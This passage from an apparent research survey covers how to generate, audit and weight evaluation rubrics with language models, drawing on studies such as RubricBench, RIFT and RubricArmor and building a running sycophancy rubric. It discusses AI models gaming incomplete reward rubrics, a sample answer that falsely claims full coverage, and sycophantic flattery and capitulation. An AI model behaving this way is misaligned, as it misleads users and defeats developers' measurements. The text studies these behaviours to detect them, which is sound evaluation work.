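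The calculation assumes that the second model is as likely to find a facet the first model missed as one the first model found. Suppose there are five more facets that neither model would ever list, perhaps because nobody wrote about them in the text both models learned from. The true number is then 20, but the estimate stays at 15 because the two lists and their overlap are the same.

The estimate can also be too low when facets are merely hard to find. Suppose there are 10 obvious facets, which a model has a 90% chance each of listing, and 10 obscure ones, with a 20% chance each. Two models working independently would each list 11 on average and share about 8.5. The estimate would be 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14, but the true number is again 20. The search looks nearly finished because both lists contain mostly the obvious facets and so overlap heavily.

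Karkehabadi and colleagues' results allow a rough test of capture-recapture on real rubrics, because the experts' criteria give a known total. Averaged over two tasks, a single request covered 82.9% of the experts' criteria, the five searches covered 89.5%, and the two together covered 93.4%. The overlap was therefore 82.9 + 89.5 − 93.4 = 79.0%, which gives a capture-recapture estimate of 82.9 × 89.5 / 79.0, or 93.9% of the experts' criteria. By that estimate, only 0.5% remained to be found, but the real figure was 6.6%. The method would be expected to underestimate the total here because the same model wrote both lists.

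Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows that the method can fail badly when two sources lose the same records. Theodoro tried to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. He simultaneously interrupted the software carrying two logs, so both lost many of the same records. With these two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then compared the logs with a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left their environment, and used a method that allowed for records being lost in blocks. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. In separate tests with simulated losses, the estimates often failed with no sign of it in the output.

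For a category set, a different kind of record might be a list compiled from user complaints, or one from teachers who have watched students use the assistant. Either should have less in common with a model's list than a second model's list would.

The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a study that extracted citations in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who uses one form doesn't need the other. The small overlap inflated the estimated total. A developer would cause the same problem by showing the second model the first list and asking for something different.

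Irrelevant categories inflate the estimate too, because the other list is unlikely to contain them. If two of the first model's 12 facets are irrelevant and the second model didn't list them, removing them lowers the estimate from 15 to 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5. The expert panel should therefore remove irrelevant categories before the overlap is counted.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program. Theodoro also lists recent uses in AI security audits and in finding mislabelled data. Nobody appears to have used the overlap between proposers' criteria to estimate how many criteria a rubric lacks.

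The closest work is *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which used the Good–Turing estimate to plot how often new rubric items turned up as more were collected. The estimate takes the share of items collected so far that have appeared only once as the probability that the next will be new. For some tasks this probability fell as the collection grew, while for others new items kept turning up.

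They estimated totals only for a related problem, the number of short instructions that improve a prompt. On one benchmark, the estimate was 337 when a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed the instructions and 1,061 when a much stronger one did. Leaving out one run at a time gave values between 159 and 498 for the smaller estimate. The estimates depended just as much on how they grouped similar instructions. Under a strict grouping rule, almost every instruction counted as new and the total seemed to have no limit, but a looser rule gave totals between about 190 and 550, depending on the benchmark. A developer would likewise have to decide whether "inflated praise" and "excessive compliments" are one facet or two.

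Spangher and colleagues also found that, on four of five benchmarks, instructions that appeared only once helped more than those that appeared at least three times. If the same is true of rubrics, the missing categories may matter more than the ones every model lists.

With more than two proposers, the developer can use an estimate devised by the statistician Anne Chao, which *STADS* (2018) applies to software testing:

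*N* ≈ *S* + *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

Here *S* is the number of facets found so far, *Q*₁ the number that exactly one proposer listed, and *Q*₂ the number that exactly two listed. If six proposers find 14 facets in total, four on only one list and two on exactly two, the estimate is 14 + 16 / 4 = 18. The formula gives a lower bound on the total, even when some facets are harder to find than others.

A developer should also treat the two-list estimate as a minimum, provided the categories are relevant and the proposers worked separately. If the estimate is well above the number of facets found, the developer should keep searching, preferably with a new kind of source. If the two numbers are close, the proposers may still have missed the same facets.

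## Comparing machine-written categories with human-written ones

Recall measures how many of the experts' categories a model misses, but not whether missing them changes any results. Researchers can test this by having the same judge evaluate the same outputs, once with the model's categories and once with the experts'. If the judge makes better decisions with one set, the categories must be the reason.

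### Changing only the author of the rubric

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets that record which answer people preferred. The requests range from casual chat to coding and safety. For each request, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and kept only the criteria that had consensus. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

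Each judge decided which answer in each pair was better under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human-written rubric. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
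| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3.1 percentage points as a judge when it used its own rubric, and a further 22.1 when it used the human-written one instead. The other judges did 25 to 28 points better with the human rubric than with their own.

A better judge wouldn't make up for a poor rubric. Two people applied both kinds of rubric to 100 of the pairs. They chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics Gemini had written. When Gemini judged the same pairs, it chose the preferred answer 83% of the time with the human rubrics and 54% with its own.

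Generating more rubrics per request didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria picked at random and 85.3% with eight.

The gap was widest on the 80 or so safety pairs, where accuracy was 25% to 39% with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with human ones. In one pair, the user asks for fetishistic content about a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the model-written one checks for the details the user asked for, so the refusal loses. The model-written rubrics did not cause all of these errors, because GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 were right on only about a third of the safety pairs without a rubric.

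### A rubric that rewards a false claim

In another example, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the format MongoDB uses and handles "all the cases". No short program can do this. Answer A converts some queries but claims to handle them all. Answer B explains that full coverage is unrealistic and offers code for a subset.

The human-written rubric requires the answer to acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic, state which queries it supports and excludes, and implement the conversion for the supported ones. B meets all three criteria, while A fails at least the first two, however good its code is.

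The model's rubric calls for a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned, and requires complete coverage. The judge accepted A but rejected B as incomplete because B acknowledged its limits. A more careful judge would have noticed that A is incomplete too, but the rubric would still have given B no credit for its honesty.

Zhang and colleagues also use this request to illustrate a judge's mistake under the human rubric. There, the judge wrongly chooses B, which contains only comments where the conversion code should be. The two accounts may concern different pairs of answers, but which answer is better clearly depends on more than honesty about scope.

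A second case is more debatable. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher under the model's rubric. Some users might well prefer a calculation with a stated assumption.

In both cases the model's rubric rests on a premise that a good answer should question. This is a serious weakness for the developer who wants to measure sycophancy, because two of the six facets in the plan are agreeing with false claims and keeping quiet about errors. A model that proposes categories without questioning the user's premise is likely to leave both out.

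### How much of the gap is real

The pairs are not typical. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- the request had several requirements, some of them unstated
- the worse answer looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long
- judge models made two or more errors in reasoning about the pair

The last condition selects pairs that are hard for models but none that are hard for people, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

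Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested model-written rubrics on twelve sets of answer pairs from more general benchmarks. With its own rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B chose the better answer 78.5% of the time on average, far more often than on RubricBench. But it chose correctly 87.0% of the time without any rubric, so writing its own rubrics lowered its accuracy. These benchmarks have no human-written rubrics, so we can't measure the gap between human-written and model-written rubrics on them.

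Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, made another comparison using medical conversations from HealthBench, counting how often a rubric gave the better of two answers a strictly higher score. Physicians' rubrics did so for 56.1% of 255 pairs, and rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone did so for 40.0%. Both figures are low partly because ties count as failures. The 16-point difference is still large, though smaller than on RubricBench.

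The figures on the content of the rubrics are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics, which recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. The researchers called any model-written criterion without a human counterpart a "hallucination", a definition that covered between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria.

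The label "hallucination" is too harsh. A criterion matched only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one, so a sound criterion that the annotators had not thought of counted as a hallucination. Long rubrics also score badly because every unmatched criterion counts against them. Rubrics from the OpenRubrics method averaged 15.4 criteria and had a reported hallucination rate of 72.6%. If the human rubric has five criteria and each matches a different one of the model's, recall is perfect, but 10.4 of the 15.4, or 68%, still count as hallucinations.

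Zhang and colleagues' own data support a lower estimate. They had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how much each request called for each criterion. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones.

The matching is also uncertain. A small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, decided which criteria matched, and it agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200. Most of the models' criteria had no match, so always answering "no match" would also have been right often.

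None of this affects the accuracy results, which don't depend on matching. Model-written rubrics led judges to worse decisions on these pairs, but that doesn't show that most of their criteria were worthless.

### Later results on the same pairs

Newer models have not closed the gap just by writing better rubrics. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was right 60.3% of the time on RubricBench with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none. Rubricon, described earlier, did about as well.

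Deng and colleagues kept the judge the same and varied the proposer on 230 of the pairs. With rubrics that Qwen3.7-flash, a small model, wrote from the request alone, the judge was right 47.1% of the time, the same as without a rubric. Human rubrics raised this to 75.1%. Rubrics from the model's successor, Qwen3.8-flash, raised it to 54.9%, closing over a quarter of the gap. A more elaborate method, which reuses human criteria from other requests, reached 53.3% with the older model and 55.9% with the newer one.

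The newer model's rubrics recovered more of the human criteria (53%, against 40% for the older model), but a smaller share of its own criteria had a human counterpart (29% against 41%). Its rubrics therefore had a lower F1, the usual combined measure of these two shares, yet they led to better decisions, so a developer who chose between the models by F1 would have picked the wrong one. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

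Sun and colleagues came much closer to the human rubrics with a different approach. Their system doesn't write a new rubric for each request. It compares better and worse answers in 36,591 examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and collects about a thousand criteria that tell them apart. For a new request, it selects six. The judge compares the two answers on each, and the system adds up the results:

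*F* = Σ *αᵢ* × *wᵢ* × *zᵢ*

Here *αᵢ* is the relevance of criterion *i* to the request, *wᵢ* is the criterion's general importance, and *zᵢ* ranges from −1.25 to 1.25 depending on how clearly the first answer does better on that criterion. The first answer wins if *F* is positive. The system learns *α* and *w* from the preferences.

Suppose two criteria about formatting favour the first answer (*z* = 1.25 each), while one about doing the task favours the second (*z* = −1.25). With equal weights of 1, *F* is 1.25 and the first answer wins. If the combined weights are 0.1 for each formatting criterion and 0.6 for the task criterion, *F* is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and the second answer wins.

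With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this system was right on 82.8% of the RubricBench pairs, compared with 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics the judge wrote itself. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues gave the selected criteria equal weights, so most of the improvement came from the weights. The system still relies on human judgment, in the form of thousands of preferences instead of written criteria.

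Some of RubricBench's pairs also come from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the system may still have learned what that dataset's annotators prefer. It still scored lower than the human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%, a difference of only seven pairs.

### Taxonomies and research tasks

Models have done better in other comparisons. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* compares machine-written taxonomies with eight that software engineering researchers had published, on subjects such as errors in generated code. Five models each used two methods, TnT-LLM and the faster CLIMB. The machine-written taxonomies covered 87% to 90% of the human categories with TnT-LLM and 77% to 85% with CLIMB.

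These figures aren't comparable with RubricBench's 26% to 54%. The taxonomy study gives partial credit for similar category names and doesn't penalize extra categories, even though TnT-LLM tended to produce overly complex taxonomies. It also gave the models the same kind of material the researchers had read, whereas RubricBench gave models only a request. Because the human taxonomies were already public, the models may have seen some of them in training.

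Language models also rated the taxonomies, and scored TnT-LLM's about as highly as the human-written ones. CLIMB did worse where the right category depended on technical inference rather than words in the text. CLIMB was 8 to 49 times cheaper than TnT-LLM. Either method takes minutes or hours, while one team spent 328 person-hours on two taxonomies.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, studied PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning research. Human rubrics for this task are especially expensive. PaperBench's rubrics cover 20 papers, were written with each paper's original authors, and contain 8,316 items. Chen and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the benchmark.

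Hong and colleagues had two models write rubrics under four settings, then compared the rubrics' content and scores with those of human-written rubrics. Giving the models extra help substantially improved the agreement between scores, and the best setting came close to a human baseline, but the content became only modestly more similar. As in Deng and colleagues' experiment, a rubric's similarity to a human one was a poor guide to how well it worked.

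The model-written rubrics also tended to be too fine-grained, to give high scores and to adapt too little to each paper's field. The excess detail could explain the high scores. Suppose a human rubric has two criteria for setting up an experiment and two for getting the right results. An agent that completes only the set-up scores 50%. If a model splits the set-up into eight small criteria and keeps two for the results, the same agent scores 80%. The ranking of agents might hardly change, but this agent would now wrongly cross a safety threshold of 70%.

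Developers already train on such rubrics. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to write rubrics that judge attempts to replicate papers on both scientific integrity and results. The researchers hid the original figure from Claude while it wrote the rubrics, so that the criteria would reflect the claims of the paper being replicated instead of details such as the range of an axis.

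### Using an incomplete rubric as a reward

A missing criterion matters more in training, because the model learns whatever earns the most reward. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives this answer full marks. A vague criterion can have the same effect. If a rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, a wrong one can pass.

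Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training starts:

1. A model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. A verifier checks that the answer really does get full marks.
3. A separate judge, which looks beyond the rubric, confirms that the defect is there and matters.
4. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

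The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision. On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1% for the original ones. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average on one benchmark going from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on writing out a bad answer. When the model only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%.

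Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 requests with each kind of rubric. The table gives their win rates, corrected for answer length, against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Before training | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
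| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

Even the incomplete rubrics improved results on 14 of 15 measures across the three models, and the repaired rubrics usually improved them more. Yang and colleagues did not count how often the trained models exploited gaps in the rubrics, and they say they have only indirect evidence that the repairs prevent it. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might exploit the gaps more.

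A test of general helpfulness could also miss the damage. If a rubric has no criterion that penalizes failing to mention errors, a model might learn to polish essays without correcting their errors and still win more comparisons. RubricArmor would find this gap only if its judge treated that failure as a serious defect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

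### Whether human categories should be the standard

All these comparisons treat the human categories as correct, which is partly justified. People who used the human rubrics on RubricBench chose the preferred answer 92% of the time, although the rubric writers had never seen the answers. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open scientific problems, reports a similar result. Scientists wrote rubrics before reading any AI-written paper, and those rubrics covered nearly all the weaknesses the scientists later found. The exceptions were mostly subjective complaints, such as that a paper didn't tell a story. Criteria drift may therefore be a smaller problem for subject experts than it was for EvalGen's users.

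But human rubrics also fail. In Sun and colleagues' test, the judge chose wrongly on 194 of the 1,147 pairs when it used human rubrics, but chose correctly on 152 of those when it used the learned criteria. In one of the 152, the user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, which favoured a long reply on topics the user hadn't mentioned. In another pair, the learned criteria failed by favouring tidy advice on improving a personal statement over the rewritten statement the user had asked for. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that some expert-written rubrics in one financial benchmark also require facts that the question doesn't ask for.

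Experts leave out things that other people notice. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, lay people who had used such services and a language model to write criteria for the same tasks. The experts' criteria were detailed and drew on professional knowledge. Lay users focused on whether an answer was easy to use, and the model focused on whether it followed the prompt. The study was small and its models are long out of date, but its findings are a reason to draw on several kinds of author.

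In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi object instead that human rubrics are static and often don't match how models represent quality internally. They found that a model can apply its own criteria consistently, which suggests that the resulting scores will be reliable, but not that they will be valid. An audit is meant to find out whether a model behaves as people need it to, and criteria based on how the model represents quality could hide cases where it doesn't.

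Disagreement among experts is a bigger problem for interpreting recall. RubricBench's reviewer discarded criteria that the annotators didn't agree on, so a model's "hallucination" may be a criterion that one annotator also wrote. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of one annotator's criteria the other also wrote. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a recall of 54% is poor or close to what a second expert would achieve.

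The developer can measure this by having two experts write sycophancy categories separately, before either sees the model's list. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which annotators write their own rubric, grade an answer with it, and only then see the automated rubric and compare the two.

The developer also needs test conversations with known answers. It can create them by instructing a model to flatter or give in during some conversations and not in others, then measure how well the same judge tells them apart using each list. Human preferences can't supply those answers because people sometimes prefer the flattering reply.

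Suppose the first expert writes ten categories. The second expert's list matches six of them and the model's matches five. The judge is right 85% of the time with the first expert's list, 80% with the second's and 65% with the model's. The model's recall is nearly as good as the second expert's, but the categories it missed lower the judge's accuracy much more than the ones the second expert missed. The developer should look at the conversations that the judge got wrong only when using the model's list.

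## Detecting bad wording, overlap and wrong weights

A list of mostly relevant categories can still give a misleading score. Three of the eight sycophancy categories describe praise, so praise makes up 37.5% of the score instead of the planned 16.7%. A model that stops flattering users improves its score as much as one that stops doing three other things: agreeing with false claims, abandoning correct answers and endorsing harmful plans.

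To measure the mismatch, the developer can take the smaller of the planned and proposed shares for each part of the construct and add them up. Four facets contribute 12.5% each, praise contributes 16.7% and silence about errors contributes nothing. The total is 66.7%, which means a third of the weight is in the wrong place.

Deleting "excessive compliments" and "flattering language" raises the total to 83.3% and gives praise exactly its planned share, but it also raises the share of "warm tone", which the plan excludes, from 12.5% to 16.7%. A deleted category's weight is spread across all the remaining categories, so the developer should recalculate the shares after each deletion.

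### Nine failure modes

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a rubric can go wrong. The current version, titled *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality*, has nine failure modes. The first three in the table make judges apply a rubric inconsistently, and the other six are faults of content validity. The examples apply the failure modes to a rubric for candid answers.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
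|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | An evaluative word has no stated standard | "Is appropriately candid" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check facts without a reference or procedure | "Corrects every false claim", with no list of the false claims |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements share one mark | "Corrects the false claim and avoids flattery" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement | Nothing on errors the user hasn't noticed |
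| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the task | "Corrects the user in the first sentence" |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria score one behaviour | Separate criteria for inflated praise, compliments and flattery |
| Hackability | A surface feature earns the mark | "Contains the word 'however'" |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades the wrong thing | "Avoids a warm tone" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria can make up for a core failure | Five points for layout, one for keeping a correct answer |

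Criteria can be related without being redundant. For example, a program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks give different information. To check for redundancy, Qi and colleagues suggest imagining the rubric without one of the criteria. The criterion is redundant if removing it would change only how points are allocated.

The taxonomy is partly machine-written. Three experts criticized rubrics from five sources, GPT-5.2 turned their comments into candidate failure modes, and the experts revised these over four rounds and 85 rubrics. The prompt included instructions to aim for seven to ten modes and to merge similar ones when in doubt, which partly explains why the taxonomy has nine.

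Experts who independently applied an earlier version with eight modes agreed 87% of the time, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.64. They found subjective language in 87% of machine-written rubrics and 53% of human-written ones, and bundled criteria in 60% of machine-written rubrics and 26% of human-written ones. Human-written rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid (63% against 20%), and redundancy was about equally common in both. The sample was only about 50 rubrics, but the results suggest that a developer with a machine-written list should first check for vague and bundled criteria.

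### Measuring the faults

RIFT also includes measures for detecting these faults. Four of them bear directly on overlap and weights:

- *representativeness*: how well the criteria together represent what the task demands
- *redundancy*: how far the criteria repeat one another
- *weight ordering*: whether the criteria that raters consider most necessary carry the most weight
- *failure score retention*: how much of the score an answer can keep after failing a core requirement

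The 66.7% calculated above is a simple check on representativeness. To check for redundancy, the developer can count the categories whose removal would change only the points, which here is two of the eight. Comparing the order of the weights doesn't help because all eight categories have the same weight, yet the praise categories are overweighted as a group.

Failure score retention is easy to calculate. If a requirement has a share *w* of the total weight, an answer that fails it and meets everything else keeps

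*R* = 1 − *w*

Under the proposed list, a model that always abandons correct answers but is otherwise candid scores 87.5%, and one that never mentions unnoticed errors scores 100%. Under the plan, each would score 83.3%.

Changing the weights can't solve this for every facet. If six weights add up to 1, at least one must be a sixth or less, so a model can always fail some facet and still score at least 83.3% overall. If any single failure should rule a model out, the developer needs a minimum score for each facet as well as a total.

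### Planting faults in good rubrics

To test their measures, Qi and colleagues planted faults in 60 human-written rubrics for professional tasks and command-line programming. Each corrupted version had one of eight kinds of fault, usually in about half of its criteria. Planting each kind in every rubric produced 480 versions, and repeating this at a lower and a higher level for 15 of the rubrics added 240, for 720 in all. Software deleted criteria to create gaps, and a language model wrote the other faults.

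A classifier that used 17 signals, including the measures above, identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time. A frontier model asked directly was right 56.7% of the time and labeled only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

This comparison favours the classifier because it received the change in each signal from the original rubric to the corrupted one, while the model was given a single rubric and could also answer that nothing was wrong. The table shows how much the classifier could learn from the original rubric. Effects marked *d* are average changes divided by how much the changes varied between rubrics.

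| Planted fault | Clearest change from the original |
|---|---|
| Hackability | Content validity ratio falls (*d* = −2.83) |
| Rigid | Content validity ratio falls (*d* = −2.04) |
| Misaligned | Content validity ratio falls (*d* = −1.85) |
| Redundant criteria | 7.3 more criteria on average |
| Missing criteria | 7.3 fewer criteria on average |
| Non-atomic | 3.9 fewer criteria on average |
| Subjective language | Relevance falls slightly |
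| Ungrounded verification | Relevance falls slightly |

A developer with a new list of criteria from a model has no sound original to compare it with, and can't tell that seven criteria are missing by counting the ones that remain. The 75.0% result therefore shows that different faults have different detectable effects, but not that the classifier could diagnose a new rubric this well.

The result for sound rubrics is also uncertain, because Qi and colleagues assumed that the 60 originals had no faults. In the earlier study, experts found faults in many human-written rubrics, so some of the frontier model's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

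Real rubrics also tend to have several faults at once. In the earlier study, the rubrics checked against human preferences averaged more than three failure modes each. Combined faults can hide each other, as when a model leaves out seven requirements but writes seven duplicates, so the number of criteria stays the same. A stricter test would plant two or three faults together and give the classifier only the corrupted rubric.

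### Why merging criteria looks like an improvement

When Qi and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, the rubrics got worse but their weighted average relevance rose (*d* = +1.50), and it kept rising as they merged more. A rater who sees a relevant requirement joined to a marginal one may call the combination relevant, which removes the marginal one's low rating from the average.

The sycophancy panel's ratings show how this could happen. The eight categories had an average relevance of 0.91, and "warm tone" had the lowest rating at 0.63. Suppose the developer merges "warm tone" into "agreeing with false claims" to make "agrees with false claims in a warm tone", and all eight raters call the result relevant. The average would rise to 0.95, but a model that agrees with false claims in a neutral tone would no longer count as sycophantic.

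Training a generator to maximize average relevance could therefore lead it to write fewer, more complicated criteria. This is a prediction, because Qi and colleagues didn't train one. Developers can easily guard against it by limiting each criterion to one requirement and checking how many facets the list covers whenever its average relevance rises.

### Do experts weight their criteria backwards?

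Qi and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics give more points to the less necessary criteria. This would be a serious fault, because researchers use these rubrics as a standard for machine-written ones. However, the raters who judged necessity were five GPT-5.5 personas, such as a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist for a review of emergency heart cases.

The finding shows that GPT-5.5 and the rubrics' authors disagreed about what mattered in those 10 rubrics, but not who was right. The five personas' opinions were also far from independent, because they all came from one model. Qi and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with Claude and Gemini models and confirmed that three of the planted faults lower the content validity ratio, but this check didn't cover the claim about weights.

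Experts may also have good reasons for weights that don't match how necessary each item is. A report may be useless without the right file format, but an expert might give the format one point because it is easy and the analysis ten because it is hard. If the weights were unrelated to the personas' ratings, about half of the rubrics would have weights that ran opposite to those ratings by chance. Ten of the 48 did, which suggests that the personas and the experts agreed more often than not.

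The 10 rubrics are still worth checking. Human experts who don't know the weights could rate the criteria in these rubrics and in 10 others, which would show whether the personas had found real mistakes.

### Choosing better weights

Asking a model to assign all the weights at once helps little. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of weighting the same criteria, using the same verdicts on whether answers met them. With equal weights, the rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of RubricBench pairs. Weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly raised this to 77.8%, and the paper's own method raised it to 79.5%.

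Their method has the model compare every pair of criteria twice, once in each order, and pick the more important one. If the two answers agree, the chosen criterion should have *α* times the weight of the other, and if they conflict, the two count as equal. The final weights are those that best fit all the comparisons (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios). With *α* = 3, a criterion judged more important than two equal ones gets 60% of the weight, and the other two get 20% each. If the comparisons are too inconsistent with one another, the model repeats them.

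Across six benchmarks, the method was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than equal weights. These gains may be slightly too high because the researchers chose *α* separately for each benchmark. The gains are also much smaller than the 18 points Sun and colleagues got from weights learned from human preferences. But Sun and colleagues weighted general criteria from a large pool, whereas RubricBench's human authors had already limited each rubric to a few criteria they agreed on.

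Another approach reduces the weight of criteria whose scores rise and fall together. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a list of equal weights by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ contains the covariances between criteria. On 350 difficult pairs with GPT-4o as judge, accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from a model and 73.3% with this correction, which is about three more correct pairs than with the model's weights.

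For the sycophancy list, the correction would solve only part of the problem. Suppose all eight categories have the same variance, scores on the three praise categories correlate at 0.9 with one another, and the other five are uncorrelated with any other category. Each praise category then gets 1 / √(1 + 2 × 0.9), or 0.60, of the weight of each of the other five. Together, the three praise categories still get 26% of the total weight, well above the planned 16.7%.

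Correlation can also penalize distinct categories. For example, models that agree with false claims may also tend to give up correct answers, but the plan lists these behaviors separately because both matter. The developer already has planned shares, so it is simpler to divide each facet's share among its categories. If all three praise categories stayed, each would get 5.6%.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) asks a model to write criteria in several roles and removes only exact duplicates, arguing that similar criteria should be kept because their appearance in different roles may indicate importance. But when one model plays all the roles, repetition may only reflect what that model tends to write.

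### Bundled criteria in medical benchmarks

Most of this evidence concerns faults that researchers planted. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used RIFT's earlier eight modes to look for naturally occurring faults in three medical benchmarks. One of these, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 labelled 29.6% of those criteria non-atomic and 65.4% misaligned or rigid.

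Other models gave very different figures. Five detection judges flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of criteria as non-atomic, and between 1.6% and 41.9% of rubrics as hackable. Their average chance-corrected agreement on which items had a given fault was only 0.08 to 0.30, though the same models agreed closely when they graded answers. A developer who asks a single model to find faults in a rubric should therefore treat its findings as suggestions to check.

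Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether bundling changes scores. They split each bundled criterion into parts, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Suppose a criterion worth six points has three parts and an answer meets one of them. If the criterion asks for "at least one", the answer earns six points before the split and two after it. If it asks for "all", the answer earns nothing before the split and two points after it.

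As predicted, splitting lowered average scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the models answering and judging, in conversations with an "at least one" criterion, and raised them by 18.9 points in conversations with an "all" criterion. A judge that had only become stricter or more lenient would have moved both kinds of score in the same direction.

Across the whole benchmark, splitting all the bundled criteria lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points without changing their order. On MentalHealthBench, scores mostly rose because over half of the "at least one" criteria were penalties, and splitting a penalty reduces the deduction. Bundling therefore matters more when a model has to reach a fixed score than when a developer is only comparing models.

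Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate items, but they acknowledge that a change in scores isn't enough to tell which version is right. If a criterion is met by recommending either calling an ambulance or going straight to hospital, splitting it would wrongly penalize a good answer that recommends only one. A rubric's author may also have meant to require every part of a criterion, if meeting only some of them would be dangerous.

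*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar limit when judges split up answers instead of criteria. On two datasets where completeness mattered, judges were less accurate when they broke an answer into separate claims than when they assessed it as a whole. Breaking up the reference answer worked better on one of the datasets, by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points. Judges can find what an answer leaves out by checking it against each point in the reference, but not by checking each claim in the answer.

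### Trying the rubric on varied answers

Some faults are hard to see in the text of a rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. The rubric checks that the column exists, the totals are right and the other sheets are unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, while another pastes in fixed numbers that won't update. Both pass, and only someone who compares them can see that the rubric is missing a criterion.

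The RubricCraft system grades several attempts and looks for differences between them that no criterion covers, criteria that good attempts fail, and verdicts that change when the grading is repeated. It also flags criteria that every attempt passes, but doesn't delete them automatically, because one of them may be an important safety requirement.

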